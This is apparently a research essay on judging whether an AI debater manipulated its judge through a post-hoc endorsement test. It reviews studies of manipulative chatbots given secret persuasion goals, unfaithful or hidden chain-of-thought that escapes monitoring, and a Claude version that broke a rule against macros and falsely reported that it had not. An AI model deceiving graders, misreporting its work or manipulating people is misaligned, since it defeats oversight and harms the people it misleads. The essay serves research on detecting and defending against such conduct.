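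An AI debater can create a similar circle on a small scale, even without schools or police. In the example of false authority, the judge believes a claim about fish because a leading biologist supports it, and believes the biologist is a leading one because the debater said so. An account of how the judge was influenced could include this fact. Learning it would weaken the judge's new belief more than learning that the debater wanted to win, because the judge would see that one of their reasons had depended on the debater all along.

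Williams wanted the principle to identify domination, but Aytac objects that it doesn't do so reliably. Some citizens accept a government's justification only because they identify with the people in power, and the way the state treats another group sustains that identity. Their acceptance fails the test because state power indirectly produced it. But the state has coerced only the other group, so these citizens are biased rather than dominated.

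Similarly, a judge might read the account and realise they agreed with one debater mostly because its conclusion sounded like something their friends would say. They may then withdraw their endorsement even though the debater did nothing to exploit this. A low score therefore shows that the judge found fault with how their mind changed, but not whether the debater was to blame. This matters less when researchers use the score to reward debaters than when they use it to accuse them of manipulation, since researchers have reason to discourage speeches that win through bias, whoever is to blame. But if they counted every low score as manipulation, they would overestimate how often it happens.

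### What a better-informed judge would endorse

The accounts so far ask people to look back at how they acquired an attitude. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, instead compares the attitude with the one a better-informed version of the person would recommend. A statement by an AI system is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs on a question further from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". It is manipulative if it does the same to their choices. (In Tarsney's terms, a debater that misleads a judge about fish is therefore deceptive, even if everything it says is true.)

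People are in semi-ideal conditions when they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think, given how difficult the question is. Tarsney doesn't assume that they understand all the information or reason well. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers can approximate them and observe what people conclude.

He also rejects objective standards, such as whether a belief is true or rational, because they could justify paternalism. A system might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to produce the reasonable belief that vaccines are generally safe, and by an objective standard this would not be deceptive.

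The better-informed person judges what would be appropriate in the actual person's situation, which may differ from what the better-informed person believes. For example, a judge who had spent a month reading about fish might reach a credence of 0.90 that eating farmed fish is wrong, but still think that someone who had heard only one debate should stop at 0.60.

Suppose a judge starts with a credence of 0.40 and would endorse a credence of 0.60 for themselves under semi-ideal conditions. A speech is misleading if it lowers their credence or raises it above 0.80, because either change leaves it further from 0.60 than it began. For more complicated cases, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no question with endorsed credence q and actual credence b, one form of it is q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1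 − q)/(1 − b)). It is zero when the two credences match and grows quickly as b approaches 0 or 1. The table compares it with the simple difference.

| Judge's credence | Difference from 0.60 | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Is the speech misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (before the speech) | 0.20 | 0.081 | |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.054 | No |
| 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.093 | Only by the divergence |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.183 | Yes |

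The two measures give different results for the speech that leaves the judge at 0.79, because the divergence penalises overconfidence more heavily. Tarsney's definition also concerns the effect a statement tends to have, so a change in one judge's belief is only weak evidence of that tendency.

Tarsney deliberately judges outcomes, not processes. He agrees that manipulation needn't be hidden. He also criticises definitions based on bypassing deliberation, since a system might be so trustworthy that people simply believe it, or might use their intuitions to lead them to wise conclusions. His test is whether people end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. By this standard, the story of the dying fish is unobjectionable if it brings the judge closer to 0.60, even if the debater chose it to exploit the judge's grief.

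This is a good way to assess a belief, but it is risky for training a debater. A trick that moves judges in the right direction on one question may mislead them on the next, and rewarding the outcome trains the debater to use the trick on both. Scoring the process can discourage the trick wherever it appears. This is the main reason to have e measure approval of the process and b2 measure the belief separately.

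Tarsney's method is also laborious. It compares people's initial beliefs, their beliefs after exposure to the system, and the beliefs they endorse under the best available approximation of semi-ideal conditions. He estimates that assessing even one model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and considers it unrealistic at scale. The endorsement test takes less work because it gives the judge information only about how the debate influenced them. But this means b2 can't substitute for the credence Tarsney has in mind, because a judge could learn everything about how a speech worked and still not know about an important study that neither debater mentioned.

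Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on behaviour, including Tarsney's, group serious deception with simpler, less dangerous kinds. For Berger, a system deceives strategically only if something in it functions as a belief that a claim is false, something else functions as a desire that the listener accept the claim, and the two together produce its behaviour. This distinction matters for deciding how dangerous a debater is, but less for correcting a single speech, because a false statement misleads the judge just as much if the debater made it by mistake. The distinction could still affect endorsement, since judges would presumably be angrier if they learned that the debater had known its claim was false.

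### Rules addressed to the influencer

Endorsement can also be part of a rule for how an AI system should behave before it influences anyone. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from them. Under the document's heuristic for recognising manipulation, it is a red flag if Claude would not feel comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or if it expects the person to be upset on finding out. The document defines deception in similar terms, as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". The document also asks Claude to help people reflect in ways they would endorse.

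One half of the heuristic, comfort with disclosure, depends on the influencer's standards, and an unscrupulous influencer could be comfortable disclosing almost anything. The other half, the person's likely reaction, depends on that person's own standards, as in the endorsement test, but the system has to predict it. Predicting the reaction is quick and can prevent manipulation. Asking the judge afterwards is slower, but it can correct a system that predicts badly or benefits from predicting that nobody will mind.

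Neither kind of discomfort proves manipulation, and Askell and Carlsmith present the heuristic only as a warning sign. A teacher who asks questions to let a student discover their own mistake would spoil the exercise by explaining it beforehand, though the student would probably approve of it afterwards. Fair influence can also upset people, especially if it shows them something unflattering about themselves.

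Debate also complicates these rules. Askell and Carlsmith apply their honesty standards, which include a ban on manipulation, only to sincere assertions. A persuasive essay that a user requests doesn't violate them, because both Claude and the user know that it needn't express Claude's own view. A debate speech for an assigned side seems to fall into the same category. The disclosure heuristic, which comes from a separate passage on protecting people's ability to think for themselves, is easier to apply to a debater. The judge knows that the debater is arguing for a side, but may not know that it chose a story because the judge had lost a pet.

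### When the debate changes the judge's standards

A debater might change the judge's standard for fair persuasion as well as their view about fish. It could first argue that only a cold person would want to keep feeling out of ethics, and then tell its story. When the judge read the account of how they were influenced, they would approve of the story by a standard the debater had supplied.

In 1980 the philosopher Robert Young proposed something close to the endorsement test. He held that people show autonomy if, once they learn how they were socialised, they can either free themselves of unwanted desires or identify with motives they hadn't recognised. Christman replied that fierce enough conditioning could also manipulate what people identify with, even after they know where their desires came from. Also asking judges whether they endorse their own standards would not help, because the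 same conditioning could have shaped that answer too.

Gentler influence can have a similar effect. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for AI systems that behave like people, describes how warmth, framing and repetition can make a course of action feel like the user's own. It concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy and that disclosure alone is not an adequate safeguard.

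The objection isn't fatal, because the test only needs a standard that did not come from the debate under review, not one that nobody has influenced, which doesn't exist. Researchers can get such a standard by asking judges beforehand which moves they would accept. They might ask whether a debater could fairly choose a story because of something painful in the judge's own life. A single debate is also much weaker than brainwashing, but its influence isn't negligible. Brief chats with a chatbot that covertly steered people have produced lasting changes in their moral ratings, and a person who judges hundreds of debates could gradually absorb the debaters' idea of fair argument.

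Earlier standards aren't always better, however. A judge who starts out regarding all stories as tricks might learn from a good debate that a story can convey something statistics leave out. Researchers who held the judge to the earlier standard would treat this change as corruption when it may have been an improvement. The judge's endorsement is reasonably good evidence of fair persuasion when the earlier and later standards agree. If they disagree, researchers need to find out what changed the standard, and they may not be able to tell whether it changed for the better.

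### When every moral belief has an accidental history

An opposite worry is that disclosure will discredit fair changes of mind along with unfair ones. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, uses the term "genealogical anxiety" for the fear that learning about the accidental origins of a belief will somehow discredit it. Nearly every moral belief has such origins, often in when and where a person grew up. A judge who learns how much their new opinion depends on a single speech they happened to hear may feel that they should abandon it.

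Srinivasan examines Williams's account of when history vindicates an outlook. According to Williams, it does if people who held the earlier outlook and people who hold the later one both have reason to see the change as an improvement. He thought modern science meets this condition, since followers of Newton could recognise Einstein's physics as progress. But he thought modern liberal ethics does not, because defenders of the old aristocratic order shared no aim with the liberals that liberal ideas could have served better.

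Srinivasan replies that Williams applies a stricter version of the condition to ethics than to science. Williams compares scientific theories with their close predecessors, such as Einstein's with Newton's, and ignores the supernatural worldviews whose believers would have had no reason to welcome modern science. Yet he requires liberalism to satisfy even people who hold the most distant rival views. Some ethical changes resemble the change from Newton to Einstein. A liberal who supported empire could have come to see, from their own commitments, that opposing it was an improvement. Srinivasan also finds it hard to accept Williams's implication that people who know the history of their outlook can't claim to know that genocide is a grievous wrong.

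The less demanding version of Williams's condition suits the endorsement test well, because the earlier and later outlooks belong to the same person. A judge who already thinks causing pointless pain is wrong, and then learns that a common method of killing fish causes a lot of it, has reason to welcome the change under both outlooks. A judge who adopts an entirely new moral outlook may have had no reason to welcome it beforehand. That change could still be legitimate, but the judge's later approval is weaker evidence that it was.

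An account of influence can also bias a judge against a new belief by describing only that belief's history. The judge's initial credence of 0.40 had causes too, perhaps including a family that fished every weekend and a fondness for salmon. If the account explains how a speech moved them to 0.75 but leaves out why they started at 0.40, they may return to a belief with a worse history. Judges need to understand that their old opinion isn't more likely to be right just because they held it first.

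Distinguishing accidental causes from unreliable ones also helps. Almost everything people learn has an accidental cause, in that they would have thought otherwise if they had missed the lesson. Discussing Williams's view of truth in ethics, Srinivasan notes the possible reply that upbringing and persuasion may be what enables people to recognise moral truths. (Williams would presumably have answered that the truth adds nothing to the explanation of why people came to agree.) The judge should worry more about an influence that would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion, such as flattery or speaking last. Evidence that fish feel pain is not such an influence, because the debater defending fish farming could hardly have used it.

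### When a badly caused belief is well supported

Manipulation can lead a judge to a correct belief. A debater might convince a judge that fish feel pain by citing a nonexistent biologist, even though real biologists have good evidence for the same conclusion. The judge would be wrong to infer from the deception that the conclusion is false. A test that required judges to give up a belief to show that they disapprove of how they were convinced would encourage that mistake.

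Williams's phrase "sole reason" shows how to avoid this problem. Discovering a bad cause removes one apparent reason but leaves the others. Once the judge learns that the biologist doesn't exist, they can set the testimony aside and consider the rest of the debate. If the debate also included sound experiments, they might settle at 0.65, below the 0.75 they had reached but above their original 0.40. They would then give the invented expert a low endorsement score but still have a retained change of 0.25.

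The endorsement test should count the invented expert as manipulation, since e concerns the process, but it should not treat the surviving belief as a mistake. Someone who wants to know what the judge now thinks about fish should look at b2. However, e should weigh heavily in deciding whether to encourage more speeches like this one, because on another question there may be no real experiments to support what an invented expert says.

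A high b2 can still be misleading if the judge keeps the belief out of habit. People often misjudge what changed their minds, and they are good at finding new reasons for something they already believe. A judge who stays at 0.75 might be relying on the experiments or might be reluctant to move again so soon. Researchers can ask the judge which reasons remain and how strongly those reasons would have moved them if the debater had never mentioned the biologist. A judge who can't name any remaining reasons hasn't shown that the belief has support.

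## Recording the change of belief and finding what caused it

Researchers have to establish that a debate changed judges' minds before they can ask whether the judges approve of how it did so. The credences b0 and b1 are easy to collect, but they can differ for reasons unrelated to the debate. Even when the debate caused the difference, researchers can't tell from the two numbers which part of it changed the judge's mind.

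### Recording the two credences

Judges should state b0 before they read any arguments and b1 as soon as the debate ends. Both ratings should be private, partly because a debater that knew b0 could tailor its speeches to it. It also helps to ask judges about the claims behind the main one, such as whether fish feel pain, and to have them write a line explaining their initial belief. If a judge's credence that fish feel pain rises sharply, that is a first clue to what moved them. With the written explanation, the account of influence can cover the origins of both the old belief and the new one.

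Some of the difference between b0 and b1 may not come from the debate. People rarely give the same number twice, and those whose first rating happened to be extreme tend to drift back towards the middle. To correct for this, researchers can ask a comparison group to rate the claim twice without seeing a debate. Suppose this group's average credence that eating farmed fish is wrong rises from 0.41 to 0.43, while the average for judges who see the debate rises from 0.41 to 0.70. The debate's effect is then 0.29 minus 0.02, or 0.27.

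Judges may report a change of belief because they think the researchers want one. A comparison group that saw no debate doesn't correct for this, since its members have little reason to do the same. Anonymous ratings help, as does telling judges that keeping their original belief is a good result.

The first rating can also act as an anchor. A judge who remembers saying 0.40 may stay close to it to seem consistent, or move a little to seem open-minded. Researchers can check for this by having some judges skip the first rating and comparing their average b1 with everyone else's. Anchoring can also affect the next step, where a judge who just repeats b1 as b2 will appear to have kept the belief after careful thought.

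*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. In the study, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India rated a policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one side, and rated it again. The comparison group instead read cards that also favoured one side.

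Among people who began by disagreeing with the side promoted in the policy experiments, 31% switched after reading the cards. About 46% switched after talking to a model that had a secret goal but no instructions to use manipulative tactics. The 15-point gap is the effect of the conversation beyond that of the cards, so it probably understates the total effect. On health supplements, that version of the model did worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards (50% against 58%), though it may well have persuaded many of the people who talked to it. For the endorsement test, the main comparison group should therefore do something unrelated for the same length of time. A second group could read a plain list of the facts in the debate, which would show how much the debaters' presentation added.

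Akbulut and colleagues counted a switch whenever someone crossed the midpoint in the promoted direction, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 10 to 45 did not. This is reasonable for comparing groups, but a reward based on b2 minus b0 requires the size of each change.

They also asked people to act on their final view, which helps check whether a rating is sincere. In the policy experiments, people who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition than people who had read the cards, but the groups didn't differ significantly in whether they donated part of their bonus. People can support a policy and still prefer to keep their money, so the donation result doesn't mean the first group had exaggerated their views.

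These corrections all apply to averages. Nobody can observe what a particular judge would have said without the debate, so researchers can only estimate how much ratings usually drift. If people who see no debate typically shift by 0.05 in either direction, a change of 0.35 is very unlikely to be drift. A change of 0.04 could easily be drift, so there is little point in asking a judge to endorse it.

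### Crediting the change to one passage

Asking a judge for a credence after every speech is one way to find out what moved them. This is easy to do, but a judge may still be thinking about the first speech while reading the third, and a long series of ratings encourages people to look consistent. Showing other judges the same debate with a passage missing is more reliable.

Suppose one debater's case rests on experiments about pain and a story about a single dying fish. Researchers randomly assign similar judges to four versions of the debate.

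| Version of the debate | Average credence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.70 |
| Without the experiments | 0.53 |
| Without the story | 0.64 |
| Without either | 0.43 |

Removing the experiments lowers the average by 0.17, and removing the story lowers it by 0.06. These add up to 0.23, less than the 0.27 by which the two passages together raised the average, because the passages partly overlap and each has a larger effect when the other is missing. On its own, the experimental evidence raises the average by 0.21 (from 0.43 to 0.64), and the story raises it by 0.10. A fair way to divide the credit is to average each passage's effect with and without the other, which gives 0.19 to the experiments and 0.08 to the story. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values, and they always add up to the total effect.

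The method requires many judges. If individual credences have a standard deviation of 0.25, then with 100 judges per version the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 0.035, so the drop of 0.06 from removing the story could be chance. With 400 judges per version the standard error falls to about 0.018, but the four versions require 1,600 judges for a single debate. Testing each further passage doubles the number of versions. Researchers could do this for a small sample of debates and use the results to check ways of finding causes that need fewer judges, but they couldn't do it for every debate in a training run.

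Cutting a passage can also make the rest of the debate incoherent, because the opponent may reply to something that is no longer there. Researchers can cut the reply too, but then they are measuring the effect of the whole exchange. They can instead let the debaters continue from the cut, which is more natural but changes everything that follows.

A more serious problem is that other judges may react differently from this one. The debater told the story because it had guessed that the judge had recently lost a pet. Judges who have never had a pet might barely react, and the story would then seem, on average, to have done nothing. The more closely a debater tailors its speech to one person, the less researchers can learn about the speech's effect on that person from other people's reactions. Researchers could recruit judges who resemble the first in the relevant way, if they know what that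 is.

Akbulut and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about using language models to play the missing judges. When a model played the participant, 22.3% of the persuading model's responses contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% when the participants were people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants probably behave differently from people in conversation. Simulated participants might also respond differently to a story.

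### Naming a tactic and finding a cause

It is much cheaper to read the transcript and label the tactics in it. Google DeepMind researchers drew up a well-known list for this purpose. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, sort persuasive techniques into six groups:

- Trust and rapport includes politeness, flattery and agreeing with whatever the user thinks.
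- Anthropomorphism means seeming human, for instance by using a name or simulating feelings.
- Personalisation adapts a message to someone's views, mood or personality.
- Deception and lack of transparency includes false authority.
- Manipulative strategies include threats, gaslighting, social pressure and stirring up negative emotions.
- Alteration of the choice environment covers framing, anchoring and cherry-picking.

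The scheme easily classifies some debate tactics. Citing an invented biologist is false authority, and leaving out an inconvenient study is cherry-picking. But a label doesn't always imply wrongdoing. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, since a good argument for taking a break may well mention the listener's history of burnout. They also describe their list as a starting point. If an account of influence labelled a passage "personalisation", the judge would still need to know what the debater had adapted and why.

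For their 2026 experiments, Akbulut and colleagues narrowed the list to the eight cues that outside experts considered most important: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the people and institutions around someone, casting doubt on someone's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The shorter list is more practical but fits debates less well, because it has no label for cherry-picking or false authority. Its definitions also require difficult judgements, such as whether an appeal to fear provokes "excessive" negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing dangers.

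Automatic labelling works well only on obvious cases. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to detect the eight cues, and it was right on 94.8% of the clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set, made from responses that an earlier version of the detector had flagged, the new version agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. But the human labels were unreliable too. On a small sample, experts and ordinary raters agreed about as often as expected by chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.046, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts agreed with the model slightly more, at 0.15, which is still very low.

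Even a correct label doesn't show that the tactic changed anyone's mind. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one, more than three times the rate without that instruction. Yet in the policy experiments the model was about equally persuasive with and without the instruction. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more.

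These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting. But they are still a good reason not to treat a list of tactics as an explanation of why a judge's mind changed. A judge who reads "the debater appealed to your guilt" will naturally assume that the appeal worked, when it may have had no effect or made the judge more sceptical.

### Who should write the account

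An account of influence has to explain what moved the judge and how the debater came to say what it said, including what it left out and what it had guessed about the judge. Researchers can best find out what moved the judge by removing passages from the debate. Those who might write the account differ in what they can contribute and in how much their incentives would lead them to mislead.

| Author | What it can know | Incentive to mislead |
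|---|---|---|
| The debater | Its written reasoning and the evidence it considered but left out | Strong, since it benefits if the judge approves |
| The opponent | Weaknesses in the speech and evidence missing from it | Strong, since it benefits if the judge disapproves |
| A separate model | The transcript, and any test results that researchers supply | Weak, unless training rewards it for convincing accounts |
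| A tool that reads internal activity | Traces of what the debater was processing as it wrote | None of its own, but debaters could learn to evade it |

None of them can directly see what happened in the judge's mind. An honest debater could explain that it chose the story to make the judge sad and still be wrong that sadness changed the judge's view.

### The debater's own explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A debater's chain of thought might include "the judge seems to be grieving, so use the story", which would be very useful in an account of how the judge's mind was changed. Researchers disagree about how often such reasoning reflects what drives a model's output.

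A common test is to put a hint in a question and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time when they used it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other experiments that cut the model's reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it to see whether the answer changes, much as researchers can cut a debate speech to see whether judges change their answers. It also cites evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although those tests used only one kind of hint, a suggested answer in the prompt.

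Written reasoning seems to be most reliable when a model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that support this, and a third that found models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A debater might need to write out a calculation of how many fish die each year, but it probably doesn't need to write anything to choose a sad story over a dry one. Its written reasoning is therefore probably less reliable as an account of how it influenced the judge.

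The problem appears to be getting worse as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without written reasoning and how much the models control what they write in it. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could give them more control over their written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Debaters may be particularly affected because debate training is a form of reinforcement learning.

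Researchers can also ask the debater why it made a move. Tarsney discusses a proposal to train AI systems to avoid falsehoods and then ask them whether an impartial auditor would find their last statement misleading. He objects that a capable system could discourage people from asking the right questions, or give answers that are misleading without being false. For example, the debater could truthfully say that it told the story because concrete examples make abstract suffering easier to understand, and not mention the pet.

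A stated reason is more useful if researchers can test it. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a method in which researchers change the factor the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. In the fish debate, researchers could run the debater 20 times with the question that hinted at the judge's pet and 20 times without it. If it tells the story in 17 runs with the question but only 3 without it, the hint influenced its choice, whatever the debater says. This is much easier than removing speeches, because it takes only repeated model runs and no new judges. But researchers have to suspect the right factor, and if the debater never mentions the pet, they have no reason to test for it.

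### The opponent and the separate model

The opponent has a strong incentive to look for that factor. It can also search for evidence the speech left out and show that a quotation was false. But it can't see the debater's reasons, and its accusations are as self-interested here as during the debate. Researchers can reduce these problems by accepting only claims that refer to a particular passage, source or test result. No study discussed here has measured how accurately an opponent can explain a judge's change of mind.

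A separate model has no stake in who wins, and it can combine the transcript with the results of removal tests. Tarsney similarly proposes defensive systems that add context to AI-generated statements. But a neutral model can still be inaccurate, as the detector's poor results on difficult cases show. If it comes from the same family as the debaters, it may also miss the same things they do. Researchers shouldn't reward it for how convincing judges find its accounts, because that would give it much the same incentive as a debater.

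### Reading the debater's internal activity

The last option is to examine the debater's internal state. As a language model processes each word or part of a word, this state is a long list of numbers called an activation. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed a way to translate activations into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the rebuilt activation match the original as closely as possible, which pushes the first model to include useful information. The trained systems recovered about 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

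These descriptions can include things a model never writes. In one training task, a version of Claude was told not to use macros (short automated scripts), but it used one and added a line to its work saying it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason for this, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever graded the work. Researchers would want to find similar evidence if a debater were trying to trick its judge. The descriptions can also show what a model has inferred about a user, such as their gender or occupation, so they might reveal that a debater had guessed the judge was grieving.

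But nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true, and they often aren't. Given a text about Korean historical records, the system named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the system made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. These checks covered only claims about the text the model was reading. Claims about what a model is thinking are much harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

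One way to test whether a description captures something that influences the output is to edit it, turn it back into numbers and add the difference to the model's activations. When Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse. When they scaled up the difference enough, Claude changed its rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, Claude tended to give an even number when asked for an odd one, because it had read in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it much more likely to give an odd number. These results suggest that the descriptions captured something that influenced the output, at least in those cases.

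Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic is now putting more work into such tools because its newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

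Researchers writing an account of influence can best use the tool to decide what to test. If grief keeps appearing in the tool's descriptions of the debater's activations while the debater writes the story, they can remove the hint about the pet and run the debater again. The account should then report the result of that experiment and leave out the descriptions, which a judge would probably take too literally.

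### Writing an account that doesn't steer the judge

The judge in the fish debate might read an account like this:

> On average, judges who read the complete debate ended 0.17 higher than judges who read it without the pain experiments, and 0.06 higher than judges who read it without the story. The 0.06 difference could be due to chance, and your own reasons may differ from the average. You had asked whether fish recognise the people who feed them. The debater told the story in 17 of 20 runs that included your question, and in 3 of 20 runs without it.

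This account separates the effect on judges from the debater's choice, gives the basis for each claim and states what researchers don't know. It also avoids calling the story manipulative. But whoever writes the account could still steer the judge without changing any facts. "The debater exploited your grief" and "the debater chose an example that would matter to you" can describe the same choice. Putting the story first or spending three sentences on it would make it seem more important than the experiments. Leaving out the averages would let the judge assume that the story caused most of the change in belief.

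Two rival accounts could make this kind of steering easier to notice. Researchers would give two writers the same sheet of checked facts and ask one to make the best case for the speech and the other to make the best case against it. Each would have to cite the sheet for every factual claim, and could point out anything important the other had left out. The judge would read both accounts before stating b2. Because speaking second was an advantage in Carro and colleagues' debates, researchers should randomise the order or have the writers work without seeing each other's accounts, and then allow each one short reply.

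Researchers can also use rival accounts to measure how much an account steers judges. Suppose judges who read only the favourable account end with an average b2 of 0.68, those who read only the critical one end at 0.48, and those who read the bare fact sheet end at 0.61. Wording and selection alone would make a difference of 0.20, which is more than the experiments on pain contributed. If judges who read both accounts end close to 0.61, the two accounts have roughly cancelled out. If they end close to 0.48, the critical author may be the better writer, and researchers would have another contest of persuasion.

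Rival accounts also can't make up for a fact missing from the sheet. If nobody suspected that the judge's question about fish had influenced the debater, both authors could argue about whether a sad story belongs in an ethical debate, and the judge would never learn why they had heard that particular story.

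## Showing the judge how they were moved

After reading the account of influence, the judge states a third credence, b2. The test assumes that people who learn how a debater moved them can drop the part of their new belief that came from a trick and keep the part that came from good reasons. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, but they exposed the influence during a conversation rather than after it.

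### Exposing a manipulative adviser

Smith and colleagues had 488 people in the United States ask a language model for advice, each sending it between seven and ten messages. The model had secret instructions to steer each person towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions for someone who asked about managing money. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true a related statement was and how confident they were in that rating.

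Before each reply, the model wrote a plan in which it chose at most one manipulative tactic from a list of 17 and at most one hidden incentive from a list of five. Smith and colleagues built an interface, DISARM, that turned these plans into labels. After the model's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the tactic's name, a sentence on how it might affect the reader, and the incentive behind it. The other 250 participants talked to the same model without labels.

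Labels reduced the average shift in people's beliefs towards the model's aim by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. Confidence rose by about 11 points with or without labels, so rising confidence is a poor sign that a change of belief was sound.

Smith and colleagues took the labels from the model's plans because they couldn't label replies reliably from the conversation alone. When two researchers independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 (where 0 is chance agreement). A language model's labels barely matched theirs, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11. The 78% reduction therefore depends on access to the manipulator's intentions. Researchers could require a debater to write similar plans, but a debater rewarded for winning might learn to leave out its worst reasons.

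The participants who saw no labels ended the conversation in much the same position as a judge at the end of a debate. Smith and colleagues then told them that the model had used manipulative tactics on purpose and revealed its hidden aim. When they rated the advice again, its average accuracy score fell from 4.9 to 3.9 out of 7. But they didn't rate the original statement again, so the experiment has no equivalent of b2 and can't show how much of the 15.3-point shift would have remained.

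The same participants' willingness to act on the advice fell from 4.2 to 3.6. Among people who had seen the labels, it ended at 2.8, even though both groups now knew about the hidden aim. Finding out about manipulation as it happens may therefore reduce people's willingness to act on advice more than finding out later does.

The experiment also had no honest adviser, so we can't tell whether the labels helped people recognise bad arguments or made them stop listening to a chatbot that an official-looking notice had called manipulative. If similar labels would also have cut an honest adviser's influence from 15 points to 3, then the labels protected people from advice in general. The distrust may also have spread to other AI assistants. People who saw the labels became less inclined to think that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind (down from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 7), while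 the other group hardly changed.

### Distrust of fair arguments

A warning can weaken good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to the language model GPT-4.1 about an economic claim that the participants believed but most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the model to change people's minds while remaining truthful. Some participants first read that the model's training data was skewed towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman beside a politician from that party.

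The strongest warning reduced the average change in belief by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had firmly believed the claim, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The model had the same instructions in every group, so the warning made people resist corrections they would otherwise have accepted.

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they weren't resisting the model by ignoring it. A judge who lowers their credence after reading a hostile account of how their mind was changed might likewise write several thoughtful objections, but those objections wouldn't show that the account had helped them reason.

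Manipulative persuasion fell by 78% in the DISARM experiment, while truthful persuasion fell by 28% in the other experiment. This difference is only a hint that detailed labels help people discriminate between the two, because the experiments used different models, topics and warnings. A proper test would give people the same kind of account after honest and manipulative speeches.

General warnings aren't always harmful. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report experiments set in a medical context in which emphasising how often an AI system was wrong, more than how often it was right, made people less likely to follow its incorrect suggestions. Researchers running such experiments know which suggestions are incorrect, so they can check whether a warning also puts people off the correct ones. They can't check this when a judge discards an argument about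 the moral importance of fish, because they don't have a known correct answer to compare it with.

### Labels that identify only the source

Much simpler disclosures often have little effect on beliefs. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy messages that were labeled as written by an AI system, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how persuasive the messages were or how accurate people thought they were.

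Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, people thought an adviser was less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. These findings are consistent if people give a lower rating to a source they dislike but are still moved by what it says. A judge's opinion of the debater therefore can't stand in for b2 in the endorsement test.

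Even a label that reveals a persuader's motive may do little to weaken the persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue, after randomly designating a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. This fell to 55.5% when people also saw a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels, but the difference could be due to chance.

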